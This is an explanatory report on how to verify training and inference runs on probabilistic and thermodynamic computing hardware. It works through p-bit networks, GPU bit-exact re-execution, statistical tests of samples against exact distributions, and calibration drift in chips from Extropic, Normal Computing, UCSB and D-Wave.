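# Verifying training and inference on probabilistic and thermodynamic computing hardware

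## What these chips compute and why repeating a run does not check it

Probabilistic and thermodynamic computers use randomness in their calculations, whereas an ordinary processor uses energy to keep electrical noise from disturbing its results. A user of one of these machines programs a probability distribution, and the hardware returns values drawn from it. Two startups, Extropic and Normal Computing, have made chips that work this way, and a university group has built a much larger machine from standard programmable parts. The main intended use is AI, since models that generate images or text already draw their output from a probability distribution.

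In verification, a prover runs a computation and makes a claim about it, and a verifier checks the claim. On ordinary hardware, the verifier can often run the job again and compare the results, a method called re-execution. But two honest runs of the same job on a chip driven by physical noise give different outputs, so a mismatch is not evidence of cheating.

### From one p-bit to a network

The basic part is the p-bit, a circuit that flips randomly between two states, with odds set by its input. If the states are −1 and +1 and the input is x, the p-bit is in state +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). This probability is 50% at x = 0, about 73% at x = 0.5, about 88% at x = 1 and about 98% at x = 2. Negative inputs favour −1 in the same proportions.

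Extropic's *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes circuits that take a control voltage as input and output another voltage, which jumps between a high and a low level. Each reading of that level is a sample. Two readings in quick succession are nearly copies, so the user has to wait between readings for longer than the circuit's relaxation time, the period over which its state still depends on its earlier state.

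One p-bit is only a weighted coin. The interesting behaviour comes from wiring many together, so that the state of each feeds into the inputs of its neighbours. The usual description of such a network is the Ising model, an energy function over two-state variables with a bias for each variable and a coupling for each connected pair:

E(m) = −Σ hᵢmᵢ − Σ Jᵢⱼmᵢmⱼ

Here mᵢ is the state of p-bit i, hᵢ is its bias, Jᵢⱼ is the coupling between p-bits i and j, and the second sum runs over connected pairs. A positive coupling lowers the energy when the two p-bits agree. The network is supposed to sample from the Boltzmann distribution, in which a state of energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/T). A lower temperature T puts more of the probability on low-energy states.

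Take two p-bits with h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0, J = 1 and T = 1. There are four possible states:

| State (m₁, m₂) | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | −1.5 | 4.48 | 0.644 |
| (+1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.087 |
| (−1, +1) | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.5 | 1.65 | 0.237 |

Each probability is the entry in the third column divided by the column's sum, 6.96. This sum has four terms for two p-bits and 2ⁿ terms for n p-bits, so nobody can add it up directly for a few hundred p-bits.

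Gibbs sampling avoids the sum by redrawing one variable at a time, given the current values of the others. In an Ising model, this redraw is exactly what a p-bit does. With its neighbours fixed, p-bit i becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2xᵢ)), where xᵢ = (hᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼmⱼ)/T. If both p-bits in the example start at −1, the first has input 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and becomes +1 with probability 0.27. If it does, the second then has input +1 and becomes +1 with probability 0.88. These two updates make one sweep, which redraws every variable once. Large networks run faster when whole groups of p-bits update at once, which is valid as long as no two p-bits in a group are connected.

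Samples from the early sweeps still depend on the starting state. From (−1, −1), the first p-bit is +1 with probability 0.27 after one sweep, 0.49 after two, 0.70 after five and 0.73, its Boltzmann value, after ten. The mixing time is the number of sweeps after which the samples no longer depend noticeably on the starting state. Here the probability comes within 0.001 of its final value after eleven sweeps. If the coupling is raised from 1 to 3, this takes more than 500 sweeps, because the two p-bits nearly always agree and so rarely pass through the disagreeing states between (−1, −1) and (+1, +1). Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) explains that the time to cross an energy barrier grows exponentially with its height, and that networks fitted directly to real data have many such barriers. The company's solution is to chain several easier sampling steps, as image generators do when they remove noise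 in stages.

### The hardware as it stands

Extropic's X0 is a test chip from early 2025, according to Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware*. It has p-bits built from ordinary transistors, along with circuits that simulate rolls of many-sided dice and sample from bell curves. Extropic tested the chip and found that its models of transistor noise were largely correct and that the circuits worked. The company says X0 is too small to be commercially useful. The XTR-0 desktop board connects X0 to a conventional processor and an FPGA, a digital chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) reports that the company has built dozens of these boards and shipped them to early users.

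By Extropic's figures, its next chip, Z1, has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbours, samples at over 50 MHz and draws less than one watt. These are design figures until users can measure a Z1. Extropic has taped it out, meaning that it has sent the finished design to the factory, and plans early access in 2027, both to single cards and to a cluster with a billion p-bits. With 16 neighbours per p-bit, the chip would have about 2.2 million connections, but Extropic lists 215,904 coupling parameters, roughly a tenth of that, and does not explain the difference. A verifier would need the explanation, because the couplings are part of what the chip is supposed to compute.

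The best-known efficiency claim, about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU for image generation, comes from a simulation rather than a physical chip. Extropic simulated a 70 × 70 patch of sampling cells that produced small greyscale images of clothing, and estimated the energy from a model of the hardware. Extropic (2026) announced a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, partly to make a successor, Z1.5, at an American foundry. The letter is non-binding, and the funding depends on further negotiation and project milestones.

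Normal Computing's CN101 is a digital chip designed for two tasks: solving systems of linear equations, and sampling by a "lattice random walk", in which a value moves in small random steps. It was taped out in mid-2025. *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from ARIA, the British research agency that funds part of the work, reports that the chip first ran in August 2025. *AI Inference Needs New Hardware* (2026), by Coles, the company's chief scientist, gives the results so far. One chip generated handwritten digits. Six chips running together generated small colour images and matched a conventional floating-point calculation with a pixel error near 0.06. Coles describes these as small-scale results that validate the primitives. He also explains that the path of the system is the calculation, so the design does not wait for equilibrium and can finish on a set schedule.

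Normal Computing is aiming for energy gains of up to 1,000 times, and its schedule has changed. The tape-out announcement placed CN201, for high-resolution image generation, in 2026 and CN301, for video, in late 2027 or early 2028. The roadmap in the company's *Normal ASICs* keeps CN201 in 2026 but moves the video milestone to 2029. ARIA says it is still unclear how far the approach can scale. Goldman (2026) reports in *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst* that the company's latest funding round would go mainly to its chip-design software business.

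UC Santa Barbara has the largest working network. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured 10¹² updates per second from a million p-bits spread over 18 FPGAs. Each FPGA keeps the couplings for its own part of the network in local memory and sends other FPGAs only the one-bit states of its boundary p-bits. The network grew out of a two-FPGA prototype that ran in 2023, according to the same paper.

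At one million sweeps per second, this machine approached low-energy states at nearly the same rate per sweep as a GPU running the undivided network. At three million, it worked partly with out-of-date boundary states and gained less from each sweep, though it still reached the team's chosen energy targets two to three times sooner. A count of updates therefore doesn't measure their quality.

Each p-bit in this machine draws its numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a digital circuit that produces a random-looking but fixed sequence, so the p-bits are not physically random. For verification, this is the most important fact about the machine.

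### How re-execution works on a GPU

A GPU, the standard chip for AI, does arithmetic that has one right answer, but it rounds, and the order of the additions changes the rounding. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in 16-bit numbers. Adding 65504 and −65504, then 1, gives 1. If −65504 and 1 are added first, the sum is rounded to −65504 because the format cannot represent −65503, and adding 65504 then gives 0. Different GPU models add in different orders, and the same four-term product comes out as 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. These differences accumulate over a long run, so an honest repeat on other hardware can end with slightly different numbers.

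One response is to accept a near match, but an operator can exploit the permitted difference. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, lists ways to do this, including hiding messages in the low-order digits and running undeclared computation alongside the declared work.

The stricter response is to reproduce the rounding. Badash and colleagues fed the GPU's matrix units specially built inputs, such as two large terms that cancel and one tiny term. From whether the tiny term survived, they inferred the order of addition and the number of digits kept. Their simulator, running on an ordinary processor, matched the GPU bit for bit on all 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications they tried. They left extending this from single multiplications to complete models for later work.

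Cankaya emulated the main blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. For the attention block at a length of 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's exactly. To repeat a run exactly, the verifier needs to know the GPU model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the number of requests processed together. The only real unpredictability he found came from a type of addition that adds partial sums to the total in whatever order they arrive. In his tests, only some routines for compressed weights used it, but training code, which he did not test, can use it too.

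A language model also uses randomness to pick each word, but the randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, which produces its whole sequence from one number, the seed. If the prover shares the seed, the verifier can reproduce the same choices. The verifier needs to repeat only a random sample of the work. If a fraction p of the records is false, checking k of them at random finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya calculates that if one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks find one with a probability of about 96%.

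### Why this fails with physical noise

Checking a run by repeating it relies on the computation having a fixed answer. Rounding error changes that answer slightly, but with enough care the verifier can predict the change. Physical noise determines the answer itself, and it has no seed that would let the verifier reproduce it.

Comparing samples is a poor way to check a run of the two-p-bit network. If an honest prover and an honest verifier each draw one sample from the table, the samples agree only 48% of the time. The chance that ten independent samples all agree is about one in 1,600. A dishonest prover that runs nothing and always reports (+1, +1), the most likely state, agrees with the verifier's sample 64% of the time, so it does better on this test than the honest prover. Loosening the tolerance does not help, because (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) are both correct outputs but differ in both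 p-bits.

One remedy is to replace the noise with a seeded generator. The million-p-bit machine already does this, and because its 18 FPGAs share one clock, a verifier with the seeds, couplings and update schedule could in principle repeat a run that stays within the design's timing limits. The same group's smaller, six-FPGA machine has independent clocks, so small timing differences could change its results even with the same seeds. CN101 also runs its parts on independent local clocks, and Coles does not state what produces the chip's random bits. Using a seeded generator in a chip like Z1 would defeat much of the design's purpose, which is to get random numbers from transistor noise without using energy to compute them.

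### Who would want a check

The most ordinary case is a customer of a cloud service. Badash and colleagues worry about a provider who saves money by training for fewer steps than promised or serving a smaller model. On sampling hardware, the provider might claim to have drawn a million samples with 1,000 sweeps before each. The customer might suspect that the provider ran only ten sweeps, sold old samples again, or used an ordinary GPU. The GPU substitution is easy to picture because Extropic is opening a remote service that runs on GPU simulators and intends to offer Z1 clusters through the same service later. Which machine made the samples may not matter to a customer who only wants the samples, but it matters to one who is paying for the chip's speed or measuring its performance.

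A regulator wants to know whether the system in use is the one the operator declared. The operator claims that a particular model, with particular couplings, produced the outputs, but the regulator may doubt that the couplings stayed the same after the inspection.

Verification is hardest for parties to an agreement on AI. Cankaya considers rival nations that have agreed to restrain AI development, and assumes that each will comply only where violations are likely to be caught. A state might claim that its cluster spent the month generating images. Its rival would want to know whether generating those images took all of the cluster's time, or whether some of that time went to training a forbidden model.

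### Samples, averages and solutions

How much a verifier can check by repeating a run depends on what the prover submits. If the output is a set of samples, there is no single right result, and only the distribution they were drawn from can be right or wrong.

When the output is an average of samples, there is again a correct result to check against. In the two-p-bit network, the long-run average of m₁ is 0.462. An average over 10,000 independent samples typically misses this by about 0.009, so two honest runs agree to within roughly 0.01, and taking four times as many samples halves the gap. A verifier can therefore re-run the computation and accept any result within a tolerance, with the usual drawback that cheating goes undetected if it shifts the result by less than the tolerance. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) uses averages to run a relative of the transformer, the standard design for language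 models, so averages may matter more in future than the name "sampling hardware" suggests. The colour images from CN101 also seem to belong in this category, because they approximate a reference image that a conventional computer can calculate.

A solution to a stated problem is the easiest output to check, because the verifier can ignore how the prover found it. If the chip solves a system of linear equations, the verifier can substitute the answer into the equations. Aadit and colleagues gave their six-FPGA machine a standard problem called Max-Cut, which asks how to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have the largest total weight. On a network of 20,000 nodes, the machine reached 14,060, the certified best value. Anyone with the division can confirm that score on a laptop by adding up the weights of the links between the groups, but showing that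 no division scores higher requires a separate proof.

### The specification and three ways to miss it

Before checking a run, the parties need a specification, an exact statement of what the prover was to compute. For samples, this is a distribution and an allowed error. In the small example, the specification might call for biases of 0.5 and 0, a coupling of 1, a temperature of 1, and samples from a distribution within 0.01 of the Boltzmann distribution in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the specification instead calls for two sweeps from (−1, −1), the correct probability of +1 for the first p-bit is 0.49, and a machine that kept running until it reached the Boltzmann probability of 0.73 has not met the specification.

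A run can miss a Boltzmann specification because the programmed energy function does not match the intended distribution. Extropic's compiler, for example, fits energy functions to the steps of a user's program, and the company acknowledges a compilation error that it must control as programs grow deeper. Limited precision causes a smaller mismatch. Some runs on the FPGA machines stored their numbers in steps of 0.5, which suited those problems. In that format, an intended coupling of 0.8 would become 1, which shifts the two-p-bit network's distribution by 0.05 in total variation distance. The run would then exceed an allowance of 0.01 even if the hardware worked perfectly.

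The device may also fail to match the programmed function. An X0 p-bit responds to its control voltage along a curve that Extropic calls roughly sigmoidal, which is close to the ideal formula. Extropic measures at the factory which voltage gives which probability, and the board relies on that map afterwards. If the map is inaccurate or the circuit has since changed, every redraw uses a slightly wrong probability. Digital p-bits can have a similar fault. Correlations in a simple pseudorandom generator can bias the distribution, so Aadit and colleagues switched to a better generator for their sampling experiment.

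Finally, the run may have been too short to mix. The same sampling experiment shows this on a real machine. The team divided 14,208 p-bits, all coupled so as to agree, among six FPGAs, and started three of the parts at +1 and three at −1. At equilibrium the p-bits mostly line up, with an average magnetization of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the links between FPGAs cut, the magnetization stayed below 0.07 for a million sweeps. With the links working but slow, it reached 90% of the equilibrium value at all but the slowest settings, and it needed more sweeps the slower the links were. A device fault, in this case slow links, had therefore slowed the mixing. The team tracked magnetization instead of the full distribution because an exact comparison is feasible only for toy problems.

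These errors call for different repairs, and the blame may lie with whoever wrote or compiled the program, the maker of the chip, or an operator saving time. The samples alone may not show which error occurred. In the earlier example of two p-bits with a coupling of 3 and a bias of 0.5 on the first, if a run starts at (−1, −1) and stops after 100 sweeps, the first p-bit is +1 with probability 0.52 instead of 0.73. A fully mixed network with the same coupling but a bias of 0.046 produces exactly the same probabilities for all four states. A verifier who sees only the final state of each run cannot tell a short run from a wrong bias, however many samples the prover supplies.

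## Comparing a small network's samples with the exact distribution

If a network has only a few p-bits, a verifier can check its samples against the exact distribution. The verifier computes each state's probability from the specified biases, couplings and temperature, then compares it with how often the device visited that state. Four p-bits have 16 states, so an ordinary computer can do this almost instantly, but large chips have too many states for this method.

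Suppose that a device draws 1,000 samples from the two-p-bit network with a coupling of 1:

| State (m₁, m₂) | Exact probability | Visits | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 0.644 | 630 | 0.630 |
| (+1, −1) | 0.087 | 95 | 0.095 |
| (−1, +1) | 0.032 | 35 | 0.035 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.237 | 240 | 0.240 |

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns of probabilities, which is 0.014 here. The KL divergence is Σ v ln(v/p), where v is the observed share and p the exact probability of each state, and it comes to 0.0007 nats, or 0.0010 bits. The KL divergence gives more weight to errors in rare states. The shares of (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) are both off by 0.003, but the error in the rarer state adds about seven times as much to the divergence.

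### The gap a perfect sampler leaves

A perfect device would also show a gap, for the same reason that 1,000 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 500 heads. With N independent samples, the observed share of a state with probability p differs from p by δ, and δ² averages p(1 − p)/N. When these differences are small, the KL divergence is close to the sum of δ²/(2p) over all K states, which averages Σ (1 − p)/(2N). The K probabilities add up to 1, so the expected divergence is about (K − 1)/(2N) nats.

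For the table above, this gives 0.0015 nats, so the measured 0.0007 is no cause for concern. For 16 states and 10,000 samples, it gives 0.00075 nats, or about 0.001 bits. Individual runs vary around this average, and about 95% of runs on a perfect device would fall between 0.0005 and 0.002 bits. These approximations hold when the device is expected to visit every state at least a few times.

Total variation distance shrinks more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. In the two-p-bit network, a perfect sampler's measured distance is typically 0.017 after 1,000 samples and 0.005 after 10,000. The example specification in the previous section allowed a distance of 0.01, so a verifier who compared that limit directly with the distance measured from 1,000 samples would usually reject an honest prover.

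If the device's distribution has a divergence d from the specified one, this error adds to the sampling gap, and the observed divergence averages about d + (K − 1)/(2N). For example, rounding a coupling of 0.8 up to 1 gives a d of about 0.009 nats. With 100 samples, the sampling gap alone is 0.015 nats and can easily hide the error. With 10,000 samples, the gap falls to 0.00015 nats, about one-sixtieth of the error.

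The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, but successive sweeps usually resemble each other. The autocorrelation is the correlation between a p-bit's state and its state some number of sweeps later. In the network with a coupling of 1, the first p-bit has an autocorrelation of 0.52 after one sweep and 0.27 after two, so its average over 10,000 sweeps is about as accurate as one over 3,200 independent samples. With a coupling of 3, the autocorrelation after one sweep is 0.987, and the average over 10,000 sweeps is only about as accurate as one over 63 independent samples. A perfect sampler of that network would be about 0.008 nats from the exact distribution after 10,000 sweeps, more than 50 times the value for 10,000 independent samples.

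A verifier can simulate an ideal sampler many times, with the same starting state, update order and number of sweeps as the device, and measure the gap between each run's samples and the exact distribution. The spread of these gaps gives the range to expect from a device that samples correctly. This range accounts for correlated samples, rare states and any influence of the starting state. Keeping only widely spaced sweeps also reduces correlation, but it discards most of the data.

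### A polymer network tested against ideal p-bits

Wanless, Bandera and colleagues (2026) used such simulations to test a network of four physical p-bits in *Bayesian inference with a polymer probabilistic computer*. Each p-bit contains a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on its past, made from a polymer film. The film's resistance varies randomly, which makes a voltage in the circuit vary too. A comparator outputs 1 when this voltage is below a reference level and 0 when it is above. Raising the reference level makes 1 more likely, so a controller can set the probability of a 1 without changing the film.

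A program on a PC, rather than wiring, couples the p-bits. It stores the four states, calculates one p-bit's input from the other three, sends the matching reference level, and stores the resulting state. Each update takes 0.2 seconds on average, so a run of 10,000 sweeps takes more than two hours. The team has since cut the update time to 0.06 seconds by changing the microcontroller code.

The test problems imitate smelling. Four sensors give one noisy reading, and the computer has to infer which of four chemicals, A to D, are present. There are 16 possible mixtures. Given the reading, Bayes' rule assigns each mixture a probability, and together these probabilities form the posterior distribution. In these problems it is also a Boltzmann distribution, with one p-bit per chemical, couplings that depend on the sensors, and biases that depend on the reading. The team designed three tasks:

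| Task | Most probable mixtures | What the sampler has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | C (0.475); B, A+B and D (0.14–0.18 each) | Move between explanations that exclude one another |
| Symmetry | C and A+B (0.227 each) | Divide its time equally between two states that differ in three p-bits |
| Cooperation | B+D (0.447); no chemicals (0.395) | Switch B and D together by way of improbable states |

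The team ran each task three times for 10,000 sweeps and measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior every 100 sweeps. It also simulated 1,000 runs of ideal p-bits and took the range containing the middle 95% of results. Eight of the nine hardware runs stayed within this range at every checkpoint, and the ninth was within it at 99 of 100. At the end of the runs, 135 of the 144 individual visit frequencies were also within their 95% ranges. We would expect about seven to fall outside by chance, so nine is not alarming. Eight of those nine belonged to states with a probability below 0.01.

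Visit counts don't show the order of the visits, so Wanless and colleagues checked the order separately. The polymer's voltage changes slowly, and readings 63 milliseconds apart had correlations between 0.35 and 0.93, depending on the device. This could have made each p-bit repeat its previous answer too often. For four p-bits, the exact autocorrelation of an ideal Gibbs sampler can be calculated from the transition probabilities of one sweep, and the hardware's autocorrelation matched it. In the competition task, both the measured and exact autocorrelations decayed slowly, so the slow decay came from the problem.

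The most demanding part of the study used nine new sensor readings, three per task. Before each hardware run, the team computed and recorded the exact posterior and the range of divergences expected from ideal p-bits. All nine results fell within their ranges. In five cases, sensor noise made a wrong mixture the most probable one, so a correct sampler had to favor that mixture. For one reading in the cooperation task, the posterior probability was 0.768 for no chemicals and 0.093 for the true mixture. The hardware spent 0.766 and 0.093 of its sweeps in those states.

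The nine divergences ranged from 0.0002 to 0.03 bits. The formula for independent samples gives 0.001 bits for all of them, and a verifier who used that as a fixed limit would have rejected an honest run with a divergence of 0.03 bits. The expected range depends on the biases and couplings, so the verifier has to simulate it again for each set of them.

Earlier p-bit networks lacked such a range, according to Wanless and colleagues. One paper compared histograms from an eight-p-bit magnetic network with simulations after fitting one parameter. Another gave a KL divergence for a five-p-bit network without stating the divergence expected from a perfect sampler over a run of that length. Other groups checked that the correct states were the most frequent, or measured how good the best solution was. Those checks can suffice for a machine that solves optimization problems, but they leave most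 of the distribution untested.

The team also repeated a standard test from that earlier work, a logical AND gate built from three p-bits. The four rows of the gate's truth table have zero energy, and the other four states have positive energy. The polymer network was in one of these rows for 96% of its sweeps, the same share as ideal p-bits. The polymer team fixed the temperature before the run, whereas in the earlier magnetic experiment it was adjusted until the Boltzmann distribution matched the measured counts.

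### Annealers and the effective temperature

Researchers have studied the question of temperature for longer in quantum annealers. A quantum annealer is a processor designed to find low-energy states of a programmable Ising energy. It starts with strong quantum fluctuations, gradually reduces them, and then reads each quantum bit, or qubit, as +1 or −1. In practice, noise and heat disturb the process, and the outputs spread over many states, often resembling a Boltzmann distribution.

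In *High-quality Thermal Gibbs Sampling with Quantum Annealing Hardware* (2021), Nelson, Vuffray and colleagues tested how closely samples from a D-Wave 2000Q matched the exact distribution. They used 13 Ising models of up to 16 variables, multiplied all the biases and couplings by the same factor between 0 and 1, and collected a million samples at each setting. After every 100 samples, they swapped the meaning of +1 and −1 on a random set of qubits, so that any constant tendency of a qubit toward one value would average out.

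With the scale between 0.2 and 0.4, the total variation distance from a Boltzmann distribution was below 5%. The researchers attribute the lower limit of this range to noise in the biases, which overwhelms a weak program, and the upper limit to leftover quantum fluctuations, which distort a strong one. A chain of three variables gave some support for this explanation. Its two ends had no programmed coupling, but the samples looked as if they had one, negative at low scales and positive at high scales. This apparent coupling vanished at a scale of 0.275.

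Nelson and colleagues drew a million simulated samples from the best-fitting Boltzmann distribution and used their distance from it as a baseline, so the criticism of the early p-bit networks does not apply to this study. The baseline was necessary because 16 variables have 65,536 states, and if all of them were equally likely, even a perfect sampler would show a distance of about 0.10 after a million samples. They found that the distance due to finite sampling mattered only at scales below 0.1, where the distribution is nearly uniform. In the good band, most of the remaining distance therefore probably came from the hardware. The annealer could meet a specification that allows an error of 5%, but its samples were further from the distribution than an ideal sampler's would be.

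However, the researchers chose the temperature after seeing the samples. They compared the data with Boltzmann distributions at many temperatures and called the temperature with the smallest total variation distance the effective temperature. It varied with the model, the scale and the annealing time. This procedure is reasonable for testing whether the hardware samples from a Boltzmann distribution at any temperature, but a verifier needs to know whether it does so at the specified temperature.

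A verifier that fits the temperature can't detect errors equivalent to a change of temperature. Suppose a faulty device weakens all the biases and couplings in the two-p-bit network by a third. Its samples then come from the Boltzmann distribution at a temperature of 1.5 instead of 1, and the total variation distance from the specified distribution is 0.12. The verifier fits a temperature of 1.5 and misses the error. With a single p-bit at a bias of 0.5, some temperature matches any probability of +1 between 0.5 and 1, so the verifier can't detect any error that keeps the probability in that range.

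Larger networks leave more to check after the fit, as long as the check uses a quantity that was not fitted. Jwa, Kim and colleagues (2026) made such a check on a newer D-Wave machine in *Hardware-aware sampling and QPU-informed Monte Carlo with quantum annealers*. Their main test used a 19 × 19 grid in which neighbouring variables tend to take the same value. Because the grid had 361 variables, they had to compare summary measures with a classical simulation.

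On these machines, one variable can occupy a single qubit or a chain of several. For each layout, the team adjusted the input scale until the average energy was close to a common target, then took new samples. The average energies stayed close to the target, but the magnetization, or overall alignment, was too low in every group, and the error was larger when the chains had mixed lengths. Average energy depends mainly on agreement between neighbours and depends little on alignment across the grid, so matching it did not correct the larger error in magnetization.

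The team also tried to predict each variable from the others. If the samples come from an energy function with only nearest-neighbour couplings, then once a variable's neighbours are known, no other variable should improve the prediction. In the layouts with mixed chains, variables two and three steps away did improve it, even after the team had fitted every nearest-neighbour coupling separately. The samples therefore contained dependencies that no one had programmed and that no choice of temperature would remove.

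### Continuous outputs

Some thermodynamic devices return continuous values, such as voltages, so they have no finite list of states to count. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) describes Normal Computing's circuit-board prototype, a forerunner of its chips. The board has eight cells, each made of resistors, inductors and capacitors, with switched capacitors connecting every pair of cells. The team used it to sample from Gaussian distributions (bell curves in one or more variables).

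A Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero is fully described by its covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each variable and the covariance of each pair. For eight variables, the matrix has only 36 distinct numbers. A verifier can compute them from the samples and compare them with the specified matrix. The board's matrix inversion also relies on computing covariances from samples. Here too, even a perfect device would show a sampling gap, because its estimate of a variance from 10,000 independent samples is typically off by 1.4%.

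The prototype's samples are not independent. Normal Computing's *A First Demonstration of Thermodynamic Matrix Inversion* explains that one long run has the same statistics as many separate runs, so the user can collect all the samples from a single run. This holds over a long enough run, but readings taken close together carry less information than the same number of readings from separate runs, so the verifier has to allow a wider range of sampling error.

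Samples can match the target covariance without being Gaussian, as they do in a method from the same company. *Error Mitigation for Thermodynamic Computing* (Aifer, Melanson and colleagues, 2024) reports that analog components can hold a setting to only about 3 to 10 bits, and that simply rounding the covariance matrix shifts the distribution in proportion to the rounding error. The method instead rounds each entry up or down at random for different samples, so that the average is correct. If a device can produce variances of 1 and 2 but the user wants 1.5, it draws half its samples with each, and the combined samples have the right variance but aren't Gaussian.

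The pooled samples have a variance of exactly 1.5, so they pass a covariance check, but they come from a mixture of two Gaussians. The kurtosis, which compares the average fourth power with the square of the variance, is 3.33 for this mixture and 3 for a single Gaussian. With 10,000 independent Gaussian samples, the kurtosis estimate would scatter by about 0.05, so a verifier who computes it can easily detect the difference. The method is still worthwhile because the remaining error shrinks with the square of the rounding error. On the prototype, it reduced the error in matrix inversion by 20%.

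*First hardware demonstration of a continuous-state probabilistic computer with programmable energy-defined sampling* (Chao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends the p-bit idea to continuous values between 0 and 1. The machine runs on an FPGA and uses digital pseudorandom numbers; the team leaves physical noise sources to future work. To update a variable, the machine proposes random values until it accepts one. The probability of accepting a value falls exponentially with the difference between its energy and the minimum. In exact arithmetic, this procedure gives the correct Boltzmann probabilities for one variable with the others held fixed. Chao, Tu and colleagues note that limited precision, correlated random numbers and errors in a lookup table can alter the distribution.

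Their main evidence is about how well the machine finds solutions. In one test, it searched for pairs of numbers with a given product while the temperature changed during each run. Of 8 million recorded pairs, 91.6% had a product within 2.5% of the target. The team divided the curve of solutions into small segments, and each run visited 99.5% of them on average. A machine could score well on both measures and still visit one end of the curve far too often. The supplement compares sampled with theoretical distributions, but the authors performed no hypothesis tests and stated no rule for accepting or rejecting the device based on the comparison.

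A verifier could sort the outputs into bins and count how many fall in each. At 10 bits per value, there are about a million possible pairs of values, so 8 million outputs would average only about eight per pair. Wider bins would each collect more outputs but would hide errors within a bin. The verifier should choose the bins before seeing the samples, because someone who chooses them afterwards can place the boundaries so that errors cancel.

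### Calibration, drift and what to fix in advance

Between runs of the polymer computer, the operating voltages of some memristors shifted by several hundred millivolts, and the width of their noise changed by up to a factor of six. Without correction, the same reference voltage would have given quite different probabilities. The controller therefore calibrates each p-bit before a run and keeps adjusting it afterwards.

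Part of this adjustment uses the p-bit's own outputs. When the intended probability of 1 is 0.3, the controller makes 1 slightly less likely each time the p-bit returns 1, and more likely, by a smaller step, each time it returns 0. These steps balance out when the p-bit returns 1 in 30% of such updates. The controller never uses the 16 posterior probabilities, so it isn't fitting the p-bits to the final answer. But it uses the correct probability for each update, so the test shows the accuracy of the polymer and its controller together. Without adjustment, a polymer p-bit might be much less accurate after several hours.

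As a side effect, the feedback makes each unlikely output slightly more likely to be offset by the next one, so the visit frequencies vary less than they would with ideal p-bits. Wanless and colleagues say this is why some runs appeared to converge "faster than ideal". In their simulations, the error introduced by the feedback was hundreds to thousands of times smaller than the divergence left after 10,000 sweeps.

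A verifier should therefore check whether the divergence is below the expected range as well as above it. A divergence that is too small can result from feedback or from cheating. On a small network, a dishonest prover can compute the exact probabilities and write out a list of samples whose counts match them almost perfectly, which a real sampler's counts would rarely do. A more careful prover could cheat by simulating the p-bits, and no test of the distribution could detect that.

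A calibration certificate from last month would be weak evidence about an annealer's run today. Jwa and colleagues chose the input scale for two placements of the 19 × 19 grid, then took fresh samples at the same scale. The fitted inverse temperatures were 15.8% and 14.4% below the target. In two similar checks on a 36 × 36 grid, they differed from the target by 2.05% and 0.07%. The team could not tell how much of these differences came from drift, the placement on the chip or errors in the reference calculation. In another experiment, longer annealing improved the match in all four comparisons during one period and worsened it in all four during another.

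If the prover has to calibrate the temperature, it should use separate samples and keep that setting for the test, since otherwise the fit can hide the error. The starting state, the update order, the number of sweeps and the rule for discarding early sweeps all affect the expected range, so the parties need to agree on them before the run, along with the measure of distance. If the device drifts, the parties can fix the rule by which the controller adjusts the voltages, since they cannot fix every voltage.

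A faulty device that passes one run in ten has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten runs, so a prover who may discard failures can usually produce a pass. But if the verifier requires many runs and all of them must pass, honest provers will often fail. A 95% range rejects one perfect run in 20, so over 21 independent runs, the number the polymer team reported, the chance of at least one false alarm is 66%. To keep the overall chance near 5%, the verifier would have to widen each range to about 99.8%.

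Each of the nine new readings in the polymer experiment changed only the biases and kept the same couplings and hardware settings, which suggests a simple protocol. A verifier could let the prover finish its initial calibration, then choose new biases at random, compute the exact distribution and the expected range, and only then reveal the biases to the prover. This order would prevent the prover from tuning the device to that distribution in advance and the verifier from adjusting the range to suit the result.

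## Limits of testing a large chip from its samples alone

The comparison used for four p-bits works only if the device visits every state at least a few times. A hundred p-bits have about 10³⁰ states, so a verifier could sample only a tiny fraction of them. The verifier then has to judge whether samples that are nearly all different came from the specified distribution.

Statisticians call this problem identity testing. The verifier knows the exact probability of each of the M states and receives independent samples from an unknown distribution. It should accept with probability at least 2/3 if the two distributions are identical, and reject with probability at least 2/3 if the total variation distance between them is more than ε. If the distributions differ by ε or less, either answer is acceptable. The verifier can reduce the chance of a wrong answer by repeating the test on fresh samples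 and taking a majority vote.

### Counting repeated states

If all M states of a chip are equally likely, the first repeated state tends to appear after roughly √M samples, because N samples form about N²/2 pairs and each pair has a 1 in M chance of matching. For the same reason, the chance that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday is just over half. The group contains 253 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 365 chance of a match.

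Suppose the specification calls for 100 p-bits that behave like independent fair coins, so that all M = 2¹⁰⁰ states are equally likely. A faulty device makes half of the states 20% too likely and the other half 20% too unlikely, a total variation distance of 0.1. The verifier doesn't know which states are in which half, so it can detect the fault only from how often states repeat. Two samples match with probability 1/M on a correct device and (1.2² + 0.8²)/(2M) = 1.04/M on the faulty one.

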